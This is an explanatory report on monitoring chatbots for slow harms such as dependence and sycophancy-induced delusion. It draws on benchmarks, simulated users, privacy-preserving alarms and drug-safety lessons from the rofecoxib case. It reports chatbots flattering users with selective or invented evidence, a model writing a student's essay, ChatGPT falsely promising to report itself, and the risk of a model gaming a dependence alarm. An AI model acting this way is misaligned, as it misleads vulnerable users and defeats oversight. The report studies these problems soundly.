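OpenAI uses adversarial simulated users, which try to draw the model into a bad reply and adapt to what it writes. A grader checks every reply, so a model can't earn full marks by recovering at the end. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) gives the share of replies that stayed within policy:

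| Model | Emotional reliance | Self-harm | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 97.6% | 84.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 99.5% | 92.4% | 100% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 96.3% | 91.3% | 99.9% |

Between the last two versions, the share of replies that broke the policy on emotional reliance rose about sevenfold, from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI found that the increase was not statistically significant, which suggests that the test is too small to detect subtler changes. The company also looked at replies during live experiments and saw no increase. It still listed simulated users among the tests for its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6.

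MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* covers more of the slow harms, including dependence and loss of skill. The team defined 809 behaviours that a grader can look for, wrote six scenarios for each and ran them on ten models, for a total of 48,540 conversations. The models showed the desirable behaviours in 68.7% of tests but avoided the undesirable ones in only 53.1%. They did worst on learning, where they avoided harmful behaviours 16.3% of the time. In one conversation, a model first asked a student for ideas but eventually supplied the whole essay.

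In ImpactBench's emotional conversations, the ten models avoided inviting the user to keep talking in only 1.7% of tests. This score is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 96.3% on emotional reliance, because the two tests apply different standards to different models. A reply that ends with a warm question can comply with OpenAI's policy and still fail ImpactBench. To learn which standard better predicts dependence, researchers would have to compare both scores with what happens to real users. MIT Media Lab calls this an essential next step.

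### How agreement can mislead a rational person

A simulated user can also be a set of equations. In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) modelled a world in which vaccines are safe and a perfectly rational person wonders whether they are.

Each round of conversation has three steps:

1. The person states an opinion, picked at random according to how likely they currently think each answer is.
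2. The chatbot looks at two pieces of evidence, each of which has a 60% chance of pointing to the truth, and mentions one. An impartial reply picks one at random and reports it accurately. A sycophantic reply gives whatever best supports the opinion the person has just stated, even if the chatbot has to invent it.
3. The person assumes that the chatbot is impartial and updates their belief by the rules of probability.

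With these settings, each reply multiplies the person's odds in favor of the claim it supports by $0.6/0.4 = 1.5$. Someone who starts undecided becomes 99% sure of a falsehood after receiving 12 more misleading replies than accurate ones, because their odds are then $1.5^{12} \approx 130$ to 1.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds at each level of sycophancy. With an impartial chatbot, fewer than 1% of the simulated people became sure of the falsehood, because the accurate evidence nearly always convinced them of the truth. Even one sycophantic reply in ten significantly increased that number. When half the replies were sycophantic, about 30% of people following the same rules eventually became sure of the falsehood. When all the replies were sycophantic, 50% did, because people usually became convinced of whichever opinion they happened to voice first.

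They then tried two remedies. Chatbots that never lied, but still picked whichever true fact best suited the user, misled fewer people. Warning users that the chatbot might be sycophantic also helped. Even together, the remedies did not solve the problem. A company that checks every reply for accuracy could therefore still miss it, because a selection of true facts can mislead.

The person in this model gets information only from the chatbot. Real people also have newspapers, colleagues and perhaps sceptical relatives, so the percentages don't estimate how many people will become deluded. They do show that a delusion can develop without any lapse in the user's reasoning.

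### What simulated users can't show

Neither Spiral-Bench nor the model by Chandra and colleagues covers separate conversations spread over months. Other mental health tests are also short. According to *K-Bench* (2026), VERA-MH uses 20 turns and SIM-VAIL uses at most ten.

Longer simulations are technically possible. *From Recall to Forgetting* (2026) describes simulated users with 155 to 1,991 sessions each, spread over weeks to months. Their tastes change, and they return to unfinished work. The researchers built them to test whether a model remembers and forgets the right things, but a developer could use a similar set-up to look for growing dependence.

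The harder problem is deciding how the simulated person should change. A simulated Ruth will leave her choir only if the designer writes that into her story or the language model playing her generates it. The test can show how a chatbot responds to someone who is withdrawing from other people, but not whether the chatbot causes people to withdraw, because that depends on how real people react, which the designer has to guess.

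Mitchell and colleagues add that simulated lives tend to drift into unrealistic events over long periods, and that a model playing someone of a given age or background may fall back on stereotypes. They also point out that simulations can't reveal a kind of harm that has no precedent in the simulator's training data. Nobody would have thought to test whether a chatbot would falsely promise to report itself to its developer until ChatGPT made that promise to Allan Brooks.

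Even over short periods, simulated users differ from people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same practical tasks. The simulators gave uniformly more positive feedback, and more capable models weren't necessarily better at imitating people. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) cites other evidence that simulated users are too predictable and cooperative. A company that relied on their ratings would add another source of overly positive feedback to the ones it already has.

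*SimulatorArena* (2025) reaches the more optimistic conclusion that simulators can be an effective, cheap substitute for people when judging AI assistants. That may well be true for tasks with a clear goal, but it doesn't show whether a simulator can imitate a lonely person in their fourth month of using an assistant.

Simulations are most useful for trying many kinds of user quickly. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) introduced SIM-VAIL, which gave simulated users different combinations of vulnerabilities and aims. The same aim could be fairly safe for a user with one vulnerability and harmful for a user with another. A developer who finds a harmful combination can fix how the chatbot responds to it before a real user encounters the problem.

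### Tests with real people

Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues criticised tests built around a single "universal" user and proposed *interactive evaluation* instead. The tester starts with a realistic situation, defined by what the user wants and how they work with the AI. For example, a student who wants to write an essay could hand over the whole job or ask for comments on a draft. The tester then states how the model's behaviour could affect the person, before measuring that effect directly.

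In the essay example, getting complete drafts might lead students to practice less, which might weaken their writing. To test this, the tester would randomly assign students to a model that writes drafts or one that only comments, and later ask everyone to write without AI. Grading only the chatbot's replies would miss any change in how much students practice or how well they write.

Such a test costs far more than a simulation and can expose people to the harm it is meant to detect. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues therefore suggest using human studies to establish which behaviours cause harm, then checking new models for those behaviours automatically. If complete drafts were found to weaken students' writing, a developer could count how often each new model offers one. This measure would need rechecking from time to time because students and models change.

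Most platforms for interactive studies support only single sessions, which makes it hard to follow people for months. Companies also change their models several times a year, so a six-month test may describe a version that nobody uses any more. The result can still be useful if later versions share the behaviour tested.

### Notes that connect conversations

When OpenAI released GPT-5.1, it explained that tests before release focus on near-worst cases, while measurements of live use can show how often a risk occurs and how users' behaviour changes. OpenAI went further in May 2026 by introducing safety summaries, which allow what happened in one conversation to change the reply in another.

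A model trained for safety reasoning writes these short notes. Mental health experts helped decide when it should write one, how much history to include and how long the note should stay in use. If a note makes a later request worrying, ChatGPT can refuse the dangerous part, calm the situation or suggest help. OpenAI doesn't use the notes for ordinary personalisation.

In tests that spread the warning signs over several conversations, safe responses improved by 52% for harm to others and by 39% for suicide and self-harm. These are relative gains, and OpenAI did not publish the baselines. In long single conversations, the gain for harm to others was only 16%. OpenAI also tested whether the notes made everyday chats worse, and found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without them.

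The notes averaged 4.93 out of 5 for relevance to safety and 4.34 for factual accuracy across more than 4,000 evaluations. The accuracy average could mean that most notes contain a small slip, or that about one note in six is completely wrong and the rest are perfect, since $5 \times 0.835 + 1 \times 0.165 = 4.34$. The second possibility would be much more worrying, and the average can't rule it out.

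The notes don't cover dependence or loss of skill. OpenAI has said it may extend the method to biology and cybersecurity, where harm is also acute and a single request can matter. A note about Ruth would be harder to write, because "user is relying on us too much" is a judgement about her life, while "User mentioned wanting to die on Tuesday" is a fact about one conversation.

### Patterns across many people

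Anthropic's tool Clio is meant to find patterns across many users rather than to help any particular one. In the study by Sharma and colleagues, a model described the behaviour in each conversation and software grouped similar descriptions. The researchers then read a summary of each group instead of the conversations. One summary described people who called Claude "Master" or "guru" and asked its permission for everyday decisions.

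This can reveal a problem that nobody thought to test for, and it protects privacy better than having staff read chats. But privacy restrictions limited Sharma and colleagues to single transcripts. Ruth's conversations would be scattered among thousands of others about everyday topics, with nothing to show that they came from the same woman.

A company could apply the same method to people instead of conversations. It would have a model describe how each person's use had changed over three months, group similar descriptions, and delete the individual ones. One group might be "people who began with recipes and now talk every evening". To do this, the company would have to link each person's conversations over that period, which the people who used Clio in that study avoided doing.

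Finding a group of heavy evening users isn't evidence of harm, so the company would also have to ask people about their wellbeing. By linking repeated surveys to usage logs, it can compare changes in someone's answers with changes in their use. Anthropic's six-month survey did this, and its biggest problem was that most participants didn't answer the second time.

The survey of Character.AI users shows why the company should also contact people who have left. Of the 439 people who answered again after about a year, 108 no longer used chatbots. Zhang and colleagues recorded their use as zero and kept them in the analysis. A survey shown only inside an app would have missed all 108, about a quarter of those who answered again. The researchers also adjusted for differences between people who answered again and people who didn't, but this adjustment depends on assumptions about why people drop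 out.

### An alarm for a gradual change

Surveys are too infrequent to catch someone's decline while it is happening. Mitchell and colleagues suggest taking a series of measurements from a person's conversations and looking for *turning points*, where a harmful change starts to speed up. They borrow the idea from research that treats some mental disorders as loops of symptoms. For example, a man sleeps badly, worries more because he is tired, and then sleeps worse. He recovers after a few bad nights if the loop is weak, but if it is strong enough, he settles into a bad state that is hard to leave.

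They propose using equations for the rate of change to tell which way someone is heading, but they haven't built or tested such a system for chatbot users. As a simpler, made-up example, an alarm could track how many minutes per week Ruth spends talking to the chatbot for company, leaving out practical requests such as recipes.

*The baseline* comes from her first month, when she averages 100 minutes a week with a standard deviation of 20.

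*The trend* is a rise of 5 minutes every week after that. In week $t$, the system expresses her minutes $x_t$ as a distance from the baseline and adds it to a running total:

$$z_t = \frac{x_t - 100}{20}, \qquad S_t = \max(0,\; S_{t-1} + z_t - 0.5).$$

Subtracting 0.5 each week stops small, random variations from adding up. Factories use the same method, called a *cumulative sum*, to notice when a machine is slowly going out of adjustment.

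*The threshold* is a running total of 5.

| Week after the baseline | Minutes | Distance from baseline ($z_t$) | Running total ($S_t$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 110 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 120 | 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 6 | 130 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| 8 | 140 | 2.0 | 5.25 |

The alarm goes off in week 8, when Ruth is spending an unremarkable 20 minutes a day on these conversations. A rule that required a single week at three standard deviations above the baseline would not have triggered the alarm until week 12.

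*The response* should be mild, because the alarm shows only that her behaviour has changed. The chatbot could show her the trend, ask whether she has been seeing other people, and stop ending its replies with questions that invite her to continue. If she has broken her leg and her choir friends visit every Sunday, she can say so and the system can restart with a new baseline. The company would involve a human reviewer only if her answers suggested danger.

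The baseline matters more than the formula. Suppose the company compares each week with the previous four, so that the system adapts to the user. Ruth is then always 12.5 minutes above her recent average, and the running total grows by only 0.125 a week. The alarm takes about 40 weeks to go off, long after she has left the choir. A system that keeps adapting to a slow change will tend to treat it as normal.

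False alarms are a problem at scale. If someone's use varies randomly around a stable and perfectly known baseline, this alarm goes off by mistake about once every 930 weeks, or 18 years. Among 10 million people, that means nearly 11,000 false alarms every week. The real number would be higher, because holidays, illnesses and new jobs also change people's use.

The company would also have to find out whether its response helps. It could give the mild response to a random half of the people who trigger the alarm and compare how the two halves are doing three months later. Some lonely people might find the question kind, while others might feel that their only companion was pushing them away.

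Anderson and colleagues want developers to offer an optional mode trained and judged by delayed outcomes, such as whether people regret a decision or make progress towards their goals. Training on delayed outcomes is much harder than training on ratings. If Ruth is happier in June than in March, the developer can't easily tell which of several hundred replies helped. Training against the alarm would be risky, because the model could learn to keep the measurement low without making anyone less dependent. For example, it might steer Ruth towards practical questions that don't count as company.

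### Showing people their own patterns

A company can also show people how they use its product and let them decide whether anything is wrong. Anthropic's *Introducing a way to reflect on how you use Claude* (2026) describes a test version of such a feature, which the company released in July 2026. It summarises users' conversations from the past 1, 3, 6 or 12 months, showing their main topics, the kinds of task they bring to Claude and when they use it most. Users can set quiet hours or ask for a reminder to take a break. The feature also asks them questions, such as what they want to keep doing themselves even if Claude could do it faster.

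That question addresses loss of skill more directly than any safety classifier does. An accountant who sees that Claude has drafted every letter since January may decide to write the next one. Only the accountant knows whether letter-writing is a skill worth keeping, so it makes sense to leave the decision to them.

But people can see this only if they have Claude's memory switched on and open the settings page. They can dismiss the reminders. The people who look are probably those who already think about their habits, and someone who believes the chatbot has revealed a cosmic secret may read a summary of 300 conversations as a sign of progress.

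The summary also covers only what happens inside the product. Ruth would see that she talks to the chatbot most in the evenings, often about cooking, but not that Tuesday used to be choir night, unless she had told the chatbot. A question such as "What did you do on these evenings a year ago?" might help her notice the change.

Anthropic says it uses the information in these reports for nothing else. That protects users, but it also means the company can't use the reports to detect whether thousands of people are becoming more dependent at once.

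### The conflict with privacy

Axios' *Anthropic's Reflection* (2026) compares the feature to the screen-time reports that followed worries about social media, and notes that chatbots hold even more intimate data. The designs differ widely in how much of that data they need and in whether they could help a particular person:

| Design | What the company keeps about a person | What it could do for Ruth |
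|---|---|---|
| Simulated users | Nothing | Give her a better model from the start |
| Safety summaries | Short notes, for a limited time | Nothing, unless she mentions suicide, self-harm or violence |
| Clio | No history that links her conversations | Help the company notice a common problem |
| Surveys linked to logs | Answers and usage over months | Help the company notice that people like her are doing worse |
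| Trajectory alarm | A baseline and a running total | Ask her about the change while it is happening |
| Reflection feature | Months of conversations | Show her the pattern, if she looks |

Once the system has counted the week's minutes, it can delete what Ruth said and keep only her average, its standard deviation and the running total. Something still has to read her conversations to separate company from recipes, and a rising total is itself sensitive. But a thief would learn far less from those three numbers than from four months of her evening conversations.

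*Retention limits* are difficult to set, because a company can't detect a ten-week pattern in data that it deletes after four weeks. OpenAI keeps its safety summaries "only for a limited time" but doesn't give the period. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) argues that companies should separately control what a system writes to memory, how long the information is kept, when it is retrieved and how it is deleted. It also argues that stored memory should be minimal by default, and that people should be able to review and revoke it. These controls are partly for security, because attackers can extract private details from a system's memory or plant false ones that affect later conversations.

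The consent someone gives when they sign up for recipe ideas hardly covers monitoring of their grief four months later. Mitchell and colleagues recommend *dynamic consent*, which lets people change what they share over time. This respects users but weakens the monitoring, because a man who becomes convinced that the company is spying on him will probably switch it off just when it might have helped. If the company overrides his choice, it no longer has his consent. The people who agree to monitoring may also differ from those who refuse. Monitoring also covers people who never agreed to it, such as Ruth's sister, whose troubles come up in the conversations.

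*Local processing* can reduce how much the company learns. The alarm could run on Ruth's phone and show its message only to her. Most chatbots still need to send her words to the company's computers to get a reply, so local processing limits what the company stores and analyses more than what it receives.

The company could still learn how common the problem is through *local differential privacy*, which adds random errors to each person's data before it leaves their device. Suppose each phone records whether the alarm went off this month, then flips a virtual coin. On heads it sends the true answer, and on tails it sends yes or no at random. A yes from Ruth's phone proves little about her. But if a share $p$ of all users triggered the alarm, the company can expect a share of yeses equal to

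$$0.25 + 0.5p,$$

and can work backwards to estimate $p$.

The random answers make rare problems hard to measure. With a million users, the estimate has a margin of error of about 0.17 percentage points. That is too large to detect a condition that affects 0.07% of people, which is OpenAI's estimate for possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without the random answers, the margin would be about 0.005 points. The method is therefore better suited to measuring common, mild changes in very large populations than rare emergencies.

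Privacy protections don't prevent wrong inferences about someone's mind. Mitchell and colleagues warn that models which estimate psychological traits from text are weak substitutes for proper questionnaires, and that many of the psychological measures reflect Western cultures. A system could also mistakenly judge a novelist dangerous for writing about murder every night.

Human judges find this difficult too. *Delusions and Harms Associated with AI Chatbot Use* reports that raters agreed only moderately on whether written accounts described delusions, with a score of 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, OpenAI's clinical advisers disagreed up to 29% of the time about whether a reply to someone in distress was desirable. If experts disagree this often, a developer has no fully reliable answers to check an automated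 system against.

A wrong guess does more damage once the system stores it. *MemEvoBench* (2026), a test of how stored memories can mislead AI systems, describes a user with a long record of anxiety who now sleeps little without feeling tired, talks very fast and then crashes. A model that relies on the old label may treat this as more anxiety and miss possible signs of mania. In another example, the model has a stored record of reassuring a user and plays down symptoms that have since worsened.

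Storing the evidence and its date instead of a label would reduce this risk. "Slept three hours on 4 May and didn't feel tired" allows for another explanation, while the label "anxious" doesn't. The user could also read the note and correct it. Someone who is manic might delete an accurate note, so a company that lets people edit their notes will lose some warnings.

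## What can AI monitoring borrow from drug safety?

For decades, drug regulators have kept looking for harms after a drug goes on sale, because some are too rare or too slow for a trial to reveal. About 4% of new drugs eventually leave the market because of serious side effects that trials missed, according to *Early Identification of Cardiovascular Adverse Events Associated With Rofecoxib Using Real‐World Data* (Moslemzadeh, Souverein and colleagues, 2026). In *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (Psychiatric Times, 2025), the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a co-author call this system a template for regulating chatbots, though they admit that it works imperfectly.

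### From the first trial to the last study

*Trials before approval* compare patients who take the drug with patients who take a placebo or another treatment. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved the painkiller rofecoxib in May 1999, its safety data covered about 5,000 patients who had taken it. If none of 5,000 patients has a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 6 in 10,000. More than 80 million people went on to take rofecoxib, so a side effect at that rate would have affected about 48,000 of them.

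*Spontaneous reports* come from doctors, patients and manufacturers who suspect that a drug has caused harm. Since March 2026 the FDA has collected them in a new database, the Adverse Event Monitoring System. The reports are unverified and can't show how often a side effect occurs, as Fierce Pharma's *FDA rolls out new streamlined adverse event monitoring system* explains. Moslemzadeh and colleagues cite an estimate that more than 90% of serious reactions go unreported.

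*Signal detection* is the search for patterns in these reports. One common method, the *proportional reporting ratio*, takes the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular event and divides it by the same share for all other drugs. The counts here are invented:

| | Heart attack | Any other event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports about the drug | $A$ = 30 | $B$ = 970 | 1,000 |
| Reports about all other drugs | $C$ = 1,000 | $D$ = 99,000 | 100,000 |

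$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A/(A+B)}{C/(C+D)} = \frac{3\%}{1\%} = 3.$$

*A Real-World Pharmacovigilance Analysis of the Safety Profiles Associated with Anti-MRSA Agents* gives the usual thresholds for a signal: a ratio of at least 2, at least three cases, and a chi-squared statistic of at least 4. The chi-squared statistic measures how far the counts depart from what chance would produce, and here it is about 39. The calculation doesn't require knowing how many people took the drug. But a signal is only a reason to investigate. If the drug treats arthritis, for example, its users are mostly older people, who have more heart attacks whatever they take.

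*Active surveillance* looks for harms without waiting for anyone to suspect them. A 2007 law required the FDA to build a system for this. That system, Sentinel, searches existing records, mainly insurance claims for prescriptions and hospital stays. Insurers and other partners keep their own data in a shared format, and analysts run the same standard programs on each partner's data. The partners are currently adding new data on about 138.7 million people, according to the Sentinel Initiative's *What's Happening with Sentinel*.

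Sentinel Operations Center's *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (2025) describes how the FDA followed up a single published case of an infant whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with a beta-blocker. The FDA used Sentinel to measure how often this happened to children on such drugs, then approved new warnings on the labels. It has also begun to scan for unexpected patterns without starting from a particular suspicion. Two of those scans raised alerts, and the FDA decided that neither needed further evaluation. Sentinel can't answer every question because claims data lack clinical detail.

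The FDA can order a company to carry out *required studies* of a risk, but only after determining that the reports and Sentinel won't be enough. Before ordering a clinical trial, it must also determine that a cheaper observational study won't be enough.

### How the harm from rofecoxib came to light

Merck sold rofecoxib as Vioxx, an arthritis drug that was easier on the stomach than older painkillers. To show this, the company gave 8,076 patients with rheumatoid arthritis either rofecoxib or the older drug naproxen in a trial called VIGOR. According to *Selective COX-2 Inhibitors*, a review of this class of drugs, rofecoxib cut serious stomach and bowel damage by about half.

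In the trial, 20 patients on rofecoxib had heart attacks, compared with 4 on naproxen. The paper that reported the trial in November 2000 left out three of the 20. Five years later, the journal's editors wrote in *Expression of Concern* (Curfman, Morrissey and Drazen, 2005) that at least two of the paper's authors had known about the three cases more than four months before publication.

Even the incomplete figures showed a large difference, but VIGOR had no placebo group, so it could not show whether rofecoxib caused heart attacks or naproxen prevented them. The researchers favoured the second explanation because naproxen might protect the heart as aspirin does. The FDA received the results in June 2000, discussed them with its advisers in February 2001 and added them to rofecoxib's label in April 2002, while Merck continued to sell the drug.

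The decisive evidence came from APPROVe, a trial of whether rofecoxib could prevent polyps in the colon. *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib in a colorectal adenoma chemoprevention trial*, by Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues, reports that 46 of the 1,287 patients on rofecoxib had a heart attack, stroke or other clotting event, compared with 26 of the 1,299 on placebo. Because a placebo does not protect the heart, such protection could not explain the difference. Merck stopped the trial early and withdrew the drug on 30 September 2004.

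The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote in *Failing the Public Health* (2004) that the danger to the heart was discovered "only by happenstance". That is slightly unfair, because APPROVe had an independent board watching for safety problems. But Merck had designed one trial to study the stomach and the other to study the colon.

Rofecoxib's cardiovascular risk may have begun early in treatment. In *Cardiovascular events associated with rofecoxib*, Baron, Sandler and colleagues (2008) followed the APPROVe patients for at least a year after treatment where they could, and found that the relative risk had not changed much over time. People often say the harm takes 18 months to appear, because the trial's two groups had similar event rates until then, but there may have been too few events in that period to show a difference. The month-long chatbot trials that found no clear effect on wellbeing could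 be misleading in the same way.

Spontaneous reports did worst. Patadia, Schuemie and colleagues (2018), in *Can Electronic Health Records Databases Complement Spontaneous Reporting System Databases?*, found that heart attacks on rofecoxib became a signal in the World Health Organization's international database only in the last quarter of 2004, when the drug was already off the market or about to be. Of the 2,422 such reports the database eventually held, about 93% concerned heart attacks that happened before the withdrawal but that people reported only afterwards. The delay is understandable, since a doctor whose 74-year-old arthritis patient has a heart attack has little reason to suspect the painkiller.

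Health records did much better. In linked European databases covering 30 million people, Patadia and colleagues found a strong association in data from the third quarter of 2000. Moslemzadeh and colleagues used British general practice records to compare the medicines patients were taking just before a heart attack, stroke or heart failure with those the same patients had taken in earlier months. This comparison produced a signal within two years of the drug's launch.

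Both teams already knew which drug caused which harm, whereas a regulator in 2000 would have had to pick that pair out of thousands of combinations. The European analysis didn't adjust for other differences between patients, and getting the data could have taken another six to twelve months. The early British estimate was also about twice the final one. One possible reason is that rofecoxib was becoming more popular, so patients were more likely to be taking it in any later month, whether or not it harmed them. Still, a warning two years early would have spared many people from harm.

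### What AI incident databases leave out

AI has no equivalent of Sentinel, and its public incident collections are more like news archives than drug-safety databases. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes the main ones. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from the public, while a monitor run by the OECD gathers news stories automatically. A typical entry concerns police in New Orleans who used facial recognition software despite a ban. Researchers can count such events by type and severity but can learn little from them about how a particular model behaves.

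The collections also favour dramatic harm. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) reviewed 71 news articles about 36 cases. Of the 61 articles in which the outcome could be graded, 35 reported a suicide. Only one relied on police or medical documents, and most of the rest relied on chat logs or screenshots. Less dramatic harms, such as Ruth no longer going to choir, are unlikely to make the news.

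Dai and colleagues propose a system closer to the one drug regulators use. People would report bad experiences with a specific AI product, an administrator would look for patterns in the reports, and certain patterns would lead to action, such as withdrawing a version. The developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body could run the system. A developer can act on the results fastest but can also ignore them, while an outside body would know little beyond what the reports contain. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) argues for a government system that collects reports from both developers and users.

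Looking for patterns in reports matters as much as collecting them. The US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau sends each complaint about a bank to that bank, which has to respond. Academics have found worrying trends in the complaints, but Dai and colleagues know of no enforcement or legislation that has come from the complaints as a whole. Analysts of US vaccine reports, by contrast, look for events that occur unusually often. The reports helped show that the heart inflammation some people developed after a COVID-19 vaccine mainly affected younger men.

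Twitter users did this job informally in April 2025, after an update made ChatGPT flatter its users. Funny screenshots spread so fast that OpenAI acted within days. Around the same time, people on Reddit described partners and relatives whose "spiritual delusions" had grown over weeks of conversation. Those stories were much more serious, but they were long, personal and hard to combine, and they got no such quick response.

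### Separate baselines and clinical supervision

A 2026 proposal by Williams and Scurrell borrows more directly from medicine. It has three tiers of outside evaluation. In the first, simulated users with different weaknesses test a product continuously. In the second, specialists such as child psychologists and experts on ageing investigate the problems found in the simulations. In the third, evaluators monitor real use, as regulators do with drugs, but with a separate baseline for each age group.

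Separate baselines for each group of users can reveal a change that an overall average hides. If teenagers made up 5% of users and doubled their sessions from 30 minutes to an hour, the average for all users would rise by only 1.5 minutes. The same increase could also reflect healthy interest in an adult but growing dependence in a 15-year-old.

Williams and Scurrell want the first tier to supply baselines for the third, which is risky because the first tier's simulated users are more positive and cooperative than people. A baseline from real users' first months would be safer. Williams and Scurrell would also choose which findings to pass on by severity and the user's vulnerability, not by the number of incidents. That rule suits cases such as a chatbot telling a child to do something dangerous, but it might miss a thousand people who each see slightly less of their friends. They separately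 advise regulators to add up mild signals before a catastrophe occurs, which fits slow harms better. They set no thresholds for either rule, and nobody has yet tested the scheme.

In *Alignment Plausibility*, Williams and colleagues start from the supervision of therapists. Even very good therapists regularly discuss cases with another professional, who can notice when the work has drifted and escalate serious problems. A chatbot's supervisor would follow conversations across sessions, look for growing dependence or avoidance, and report even subtle harm as an adverse event. This would be hard to scale, because a therapist may have a few dozen clients while a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users. A realistic version would have clinicians review a random sample of people who had agreed to it, with software covering the rest.

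Supervision is one part of a larger argument that Williams and colleagues want developers to make. Drug companies show *biological plausibility*, a well-supported account of how a product works in the body. Chatbot developers would similarly show that their stated values, training and oversight should together produce safe behaviour. But a plausible account can mislead. In the rofecoxib case, the idea that naproxen protected the heart made biological sense, and people used it to help explain away 20 heart attacks. Williams and colleagues also ask for evidence from real use, and they concede that the science needed to judge such arguments is still immature.

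### A product that changes every few months

Rofecoxib was the same molecule in 2004 as in 1999, but OpenAI's versions of GPT-4o lasted about ten weeks each. The two years that the British method needed would have covered about ten versions. Regulators still monitor flu vaccines, which change most years, so changes to a product don't make monitoring impossible.

The software should therefore automatically attach a version label to every report about a chatbot, because few users know which version they have. The label should cover the model, its standing instructions and features such as memory, since changing any of these can change the replies. For slow harms, the report should also list the versions the user had before, because someone who becomes ill in the first week of a new version may have been harmed by an earlier one.

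Few chatbot versions stay in use long enough to show a slow harm, so analysts would have to pool those that share a suspect feature, such as a high score for sycophancy. Drug regulators face a similar choice with drugs of the same class, and the FDA warned in *Vioxx (rofecoxib) Questions and Answers* (2004) that results for one drug don't necessarily apply to the others. Pooled results for chatbots would need the same caution, because two equally sycophantic versions may differ in other ways that matter more.

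### What counts as a dose?

Patients given rofecoxib in the APPROVe trial took 25 milligrams a day. A chatbot user's exposure is harder to measure, because an hour of fixing spreadsheets is hardly the same dose as an hour of talking about a dead husband. *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk*, a review of psychiatric cases, describes one pattern of use as repeated, prolonged and emotionally immersive, but notes that its intensity was "not systematically quantified".

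Data on drug doses can be incomplete and hard to interpret. When a British record lacked the daily dose, Moslemzadeh and colleagues assumed that the patient took the drug only as needed and entered a value of 0.5. They also found almost the same added risk at low doses (19%) and high doses (17%). Duration seemed to matter more, since the risk was clearly higher only in people who had taken rofecoxib continuously for more than three months.

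Duration is easy to record for a chatbot too. A monitoring system could log how many months someone has used it regularly, how many days a week they use it, how much of that use is for companionship, and whether its memory feature is on. As with subgroups, analysts should choose these measures before they see the results.

A harder problem, familiar from the studies of loneliness, is that people may use a chatbot more because they are already unwell. If a man slept badly before a breakdown and talked to a chatbot at three in the morning, analysts using the British method would find a sharp increase in use even if the chatbot had not contributed to the breakdown. This is less of a problem with arthritis tablets, because an approaching heart attack rarely leads people to take more of them. The comparison could still produce a signal, but researchers would need an experiment to test whether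 the chatbot caused the harm.

### Who would report a harm that the user hasn't noticed?

Spontaneous reporting works best for unusual events that happen soon after the exposure. If a chatbot helped convince a man that he had invented faster-than-light travel, the case would stand out in a reporting system. Loneliness, like the heart attacks among people taking rofecoxib, is common and has many other causes, so neither Ruth nor her doctor has any reason to blame the chatbot. *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026) similarly warns that user complaints are unlikely to be enough for health products that use generative AI.

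Other people may notice harm before the user does. Dai and colleagues would let family and friends file reports, including reports about weeks of conversation instead of a single reply. Ruth's sister could write that Ruth stopped answering the phone in the spring and talked about the chatbot constantly. Ruth wouldn't have agreed to the report, so the administrator should use it to look for patterns, not to investigate her.

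Doctors could also ask patients about chatbot use, as they do about alcohol, and record the answer. With enough of these records, researchers could look for harm before anyone suspects it. A fuller version could follow Sentinel's design, with the chatbot company keeping its usage data, hospitals keeping their medical records, and both sharing only grouped results. Linking the two datasets would be harder than Sentinel's work with insurance claims alone, because someone would have to match each account to a patient, with that patient's consent.

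Even then, medical records would show psychosis, overdoses and perhaps antidepressant prescriptions, but they wouldn't show that someone had missed choir practice. The nearest equivalent of Sentinel for loneliness and lost skills is a short survey sent every few months to a random sample of users, whether or not they have complained.

### Reports per user

Williams and Scurrell cite counts of AI incidents that rose from 149 in 2023 to 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, but the counts alone can't show whether AI became more dangerous. The increase from 2024 to 2025 was 55%. If AI use doubled over that year, the rate of incidents relative to use fell by about 22%. If use grew by a fifth, the rate rose by about 30%.

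If AI companies published the monthly user counts they already have for each version, by age group and country, analysts could calculate reporting rates. For example, 300 reports of dependence is a rate of 3 per 100,000 among 10 million users, but 15 per 100,000 among 2 million. A difference this large deserves investigation, although the second group may just be more willing to report.

Publicity can also change how many people report. After the withdrawal of rofecoxib, reports surged because of news coverage and perhaps lawsuits, though nobody was still taking the drug. A widely read story about a chatbot could do the same. Each report therefore needs to include both the date the harm began and the date someone reported it, so that analysts can tell whether harm increased or only reporting did.

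Until companies publish user numbers, analysts can use the proportional reporting ratio as a partial substitute. Suppose 60 of 1,000 complaints (6%) about one version mention dependence, compared with 2% of complaints about other versions. The ratio is 3, which is a signal. If that version then crashes for a day and 2,000 people complain about the crash, only 60 of 3,000 complaints, or 2%, mention dependence. The ratio falls to 1 and the signal disappears, although nobody is any less dependent. Analysts would have to count technical complaints separately.

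Once a signal of possible harm appears, chatbot companies can test it faster than drug companies can. The APPROVe trial began enrolling patients in 2000 and produced its result in 2004. A chatbot company can randomly assign a million willing users to a less flattering version within a week and survey them three months later.

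## Who has the data, the motive and the duty to look for slow harms?

Only the chatbot company can run that experiment, because only it has the users, the versions and the logs. Outsiders depend mostly on what the company chooses to share, and its own staff often have stronger reasons to work on something else.

### Who can see the data

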